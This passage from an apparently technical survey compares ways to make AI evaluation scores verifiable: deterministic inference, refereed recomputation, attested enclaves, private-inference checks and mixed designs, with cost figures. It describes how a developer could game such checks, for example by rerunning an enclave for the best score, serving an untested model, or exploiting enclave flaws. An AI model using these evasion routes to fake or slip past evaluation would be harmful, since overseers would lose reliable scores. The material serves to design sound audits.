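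An auditor can repeat the run if the developer recorded the right conditions. Using ordinary inference software on NVIDIA GPUs, Cankaya got identical bits on every repeat after fixing five things:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the software splits the model across GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step, which is one whole number per step

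Some code for low-precision integer weights is an exception, because it adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. This problem affected Kimi-K2-Thinking and one configuration of Qwen 3 8B, so an evaluator who wants a 4-bit judge should check for such code first. The auditor may not need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicts each rounding decision of several NVIDIA chips. For Qwen 3 4B on a 4,000-token text, the emulator's attention calculation matched the GPU's in all 71 million values.

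The alternative is inference software that keeps the order of addition fixed whatever else the server is doing. Two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang, have modes for this, and each can use either of two versions of the attention code, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested all four combinations on two small models. They compared the complete list of next-token scores between runs and counted the pairs that matched exactly:

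| Software | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama 3.1 8B, one pass or token by token | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, one pass or token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
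| SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

An auditor can check a finished verdict most quickly by running the judge once over the whole text, as the provers do, but the judge originally wrote that verdict one token at a time. On Gemma 3, the two methods rarely gave bit-identical scores. Many of the verdicts would still have agreed, though, because a mismatch in the scores doesn't have to change the highest-scoring token.

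Vosti is an inference program by the same team. It chooses its GPU code in advance, and computer-checked proofs show that batching and reusing earlier results can't change a request's scores, provided that the compiler and a few other trusted parts work correctly. It writes text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than ordinary vLLM. Qin and colleagues add that a deterministic system can still be wrong in the same way every time. Two auditors who use the same faulty software will therefore reach the same wrong verdict.

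A company that serves other customers doesn't have to slow down its whole service for an evaluation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text normally, then, for requests that need determinism, recomputes it in a fixed order and corrects any tokens that differ.

### Settling disagreements with a referee

Once honest runs always agree, a disagreement shows that somebody's run is wrong. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues use this to check computation without repeating all of it. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. Otherwise a referee, who may have little computing power, finds the one operation where they parted ways. Suppose one provider says that the judge passed an essay and another says that it failed:

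1. Each provider sends the referee a hash of its results after every token, and the referee finds the first token where the hashes differ.
2. For that token, each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model. The referee finds the first operation that differs.
3. If the providers agree on that operation's inputs but not on its output, the referee recomputes it and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

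If the providers disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the committed weights or the earlier operation that produced it. Recomputing one operation takes roughly 1% of the resources needed to run the model.

The correct result wins as long as one provider is honest. If both report the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. The client would normally be the developer, which wants a good score, so readers have reason to trust the result only if someone else chose the providers. The providers also have to see the essays.

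Arun and colleagues wrote their own GPU operations so that honest runs would give the same results on different hardware. Their matrix multiplication adds the terms of each sum one after another, but computes many sums in parallel. This made inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 98% longer on an A100. With two providers, the total is about four times the work of one ordinary run. The operations supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, which rules out most large judges. In 2025, the paper estimated that cryptographic proofs took at least 10,000 times the work of the computation itself, which made them look impractical. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the work, so refereeing now takes about one-twentieth of the work of proving.

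Gensyn, the company where most of the Verde team worked, has built a grading service on Verde. According to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, the service combines Verde with software that produces bit-for-bit identical results on different devices, and is meant to replace judges behind closed interfaces, which can change without notice. It was first used in a game where models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence was revealed step by step. Early correct bets paid more, and the judge decided the winner. The announcement reports neither the judge's accuracy nor the cost of a verdict. The service's compiler is proprietary, so repeating a verdict apparently requires Gensyn's software.

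### Running the grader in attested hardware

An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs there. Remote attestation lets a reader check which software the enclave loaded. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes that software and signs the hash with a key that can't leave the chip. The reader checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the published grader.

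Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete evaluation around it:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. If the model has to be quantised, an enclave does this and signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the smaller copy.
3. A fresh enclave starts, creates a key pair and signs a statement containing the public key. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then use the key to send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
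4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in the model or the test can't interfere with anything else. It publishes the overall result and a signed statement in a public log.
5. When a customer uses the model later, another enclave checks the model's hash against the log. It then signs a statement linking the prompt, the reply and the test result.

The last step catches a developer that tests one model and serves another. According to the text, the statement signed in the fourth step ties the score to the model and the test, but the algorithm as printed signs only the hashes of the model and the test. An implementation has to sign the score too, or a developer could attach any score to a genuine signature.

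The team tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions. XSum asks for summaries, which a program compares with reference summaries. ToxicChat tests whether a model writes toxic replies, which a small classifier detects. The team also lists benchmarks graded by a language model as a category but didn't run one.

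On MMLU, the model in the enclave scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the unquantised model on a GPU. Excluding the roughly 52 of 500 replies that the grader couldn't parse raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. The 4-bit model also scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these differences to random sampling of tokens. A developer could therefore run the enclave several times and publish the best result with a genuine signature. To prevent this, the evaluator can have the model always choose its highest-scoring token and require every start of the enclave to be logged.

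| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, at the same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| L40S GPU, no enclave, unquantised model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as the same cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the cores without an enclave and the GPU. If these rates apply to every token a judge reads or writes, marking 500 essays (650,000 tokens) would take about four days and cost $38 in the enclave, compared with 54 minutes and 78 cents on the GPU. At FlashProve's rate, proving the same number of tokens for a far larger judge would take 1.6 hours.

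Most of that gap came from the lack of a GPU, and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can now run as part of an enclave. In 2024, Rajore and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% for Llama 2 7B on an H100. Later measurements vary more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that an ordinary cloud machine produced 17.7% more tokens than a protected one with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 21.1% more with a larger model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports slowdowns on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with well-tuned software and 30% to 40% with software as shipped. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they didn't test whether the protection holds.

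These results suggest that the performance penalty may be larger for judges than for chatbots. The penalty was high when a model ran on several GPUs and read long prompts but wrote short replies, because the GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other. A judge that reads 1,100 tokens and writes 200 has this kind of workload, so an evaluator should choose one that fits on a single GPU. Even a 40% penalty is far smaller than the overhead of a proof.

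An enclave can also run the benchmark's usual software, so the judge can use its original floating-point weights and a unit-test grader can keep its Linux container. If the tests for one SWE-bench item run for a minute, 500 items take about eight hours on one processor core. Proving the same items with the zkVM provers would take a GPU 48 to 300 days.

In return, readers have to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who obtained its signing key could sign statements about runs that never happened. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around the protection. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that watch patterns in the encrypted memory, interrupt the enclave at chosen moments, or trick the processor into treating two addresses as the same memory. The signed statement includes the firmware version, so readers can reject versions with known flaws, but they usually learn about a flaw only after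 some scores have been published using the affected version. Several such attacks need control of the machine. A developer that keeps the enclave in its own data centre has that control and a motive to misuse it, so somebody else should own the machine.

An evaluator can run the same test on hardware from two manufacturers, so that faking a score requires breaking the security of both. This makes a leak more likely, however, because a flaw in either one exposes the model and the test.

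### Checks built into private inference

Some protocols let a client use a model on a provider's computer without revealing the prompt, and a few of these also let the client check that the provider ran the right model. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026), the client inserts three test tokens at random places in the prompt and arranges the model's attention so that they and the real prompt don't affect each other. A trusted party has already published the genuine model's scores for many such triples. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the real model on all of them, and the client compares the resulting scores with the published ones.

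The comparison can detect a single step of further training, which changed the scores by at least 471, whereas running the same model in different batches changed them by at most 10.9 in total. A provider could still cheat by skipping a few tokens and hoping that they aren't the ones tested. A second protocol therefore mixes one of 100 random signals into the prompt and checks that a small predictor can recover that signal from the output at every token.

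The predictor is right about 99% of the time. If that rate applies to each token independently, an honest provider passes the check on a 128-token prompt only 28% of the time, and almost never on a judge's prompt of 1,100 tokens, so the client would have to accept some wrong predictions.

Pal and colleagues report that the second protocol is about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, the proof system from 2024. A 100-token reply from Llama 2 7B took about 38 minutes, compared with ten hours for zkLLM. But provers have since improved by more than that. FlashProve handles 17 tokens a second for a single request to a larger model, so a text of that length would take about 13 seconds.

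SIGMA, the private protocol behind those timings, splits the work between two servers that must not collude. When Rajore and colleagues used it for private benchmarking, the servers exchanged about 39 gigabytes for every sample. Gupta and colleagues report that their two-server protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA. The client checks the result against information that the model's owner posts with the weights, and the check works even if both servers misbehave, as long as they don't collude.

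All these checks convince only the client. In the protocol by Pal and colleagues, for example, the client knows where the test tokens are, so a client that wanted to deceive readers could tell the provider their positions or invent the exchange. The protocols are more useful when an evaluator has confidential questions and wants to test an open model that is too big for its own machines. The evaluator is then the client, and the protocol hides the questions from the computer that runs the model.

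### Mixed designs

A developer can prove the candidate's answers and have an enclave grade them. The model proof includes a public commitment to each answer, as in a fully proved evaluation. The developer sends the answers, with the random numbers used to make the commitments, to an enclave that holds the judge and the evaluator's items. The enclave recomputes the commitments, runs the judge, and signs the total together with the commitments and the hashes of the judge and the items. A reader checks the proof and the signature, and confirms that both refer to the same commitments.

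If the candidate and the judge are of similar size, proving the judge's grading as well as the candidate's answers more than doubles the proving time, while grading in an enclave adds perhaps 2%. The candidate's weights never enter the enclave, so a hardware flaw could leak the answers or produce a false total but couldn't expose the model. Someone could correct a false total by grading the committed answers again on sound hardware or by proving the verdicts.

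The evaluator can catch such a flaw early by asking for proofs of a random sample of verdicts after the enclave has signed. If 5% of the grades are false, proving 60 of 500 verdicts has a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The enclave then has to run the same quantised judge as the prover, or honest verdicts will sometimes differ. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also proves only the requests that an auditor selects, but it does not need identical arithmetic, because it measures how far the model's scores were from those of the committed full-precision version. Tolerating some difference in scores would let a developer choose the verdict on close answers, as would FlashProve's more flexible setting.

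*EigenAI* (2026), by Alves, Stephens and colleagues, describes a company's system that, by contrast, uses enclaves only when someone challenges a result. An operator runs a deterministic model on an ordinary GPU, then publishes the encrypted prompt and reply, which anyone can challenge for a limited time. If someone does, a group of verifiers repeats the run inside enclaves, which receive the decryption key only after attestation. The operator loses a deposit unless at least two thirds of the group reproduce its reply exactly. Outsiders can't spot a suspicious grade on an encrypted answer, so for hidden evaluations the challenges would have to be random.

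In every row of the table except the last, the developer proves the candidate's run. The cost is the judge's computation, given as a multiple of one ordinary run.

| Design | Cost of the judge | Who could see the answers | What readers have to trust, besides the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved judge | 72 to 94 | Only the developer | The proof system and its software |
| Published answers | 1 for each reader who re-grades | Everyone | Nothing more |
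| Refereed judge | About 4 | The providers | That one provider is honest |
| Judge run openly, with challenges settled in enclaves | 1, plus the re-runs | The operator, and anyone who breaks an enclave | That somebody challenges, most verifiers are honest and the enclaves are sound |
| Attested judge | 1.01 to 1.4 | Anyone who breaks the enclave | The hardware manufacturer |
| Attested judge, with 60 of 500 verdicts proved | About 10 to 13 | Anyone who breaks the enclave | The manufacturer, for errors in fewer than about 5% of grades |
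| Attested candidate and attested judge | 1.01 to 1.4 | Anyone who breaks the enclave, who could also take the weights | The manufacturer, for the answers as well as the grades |
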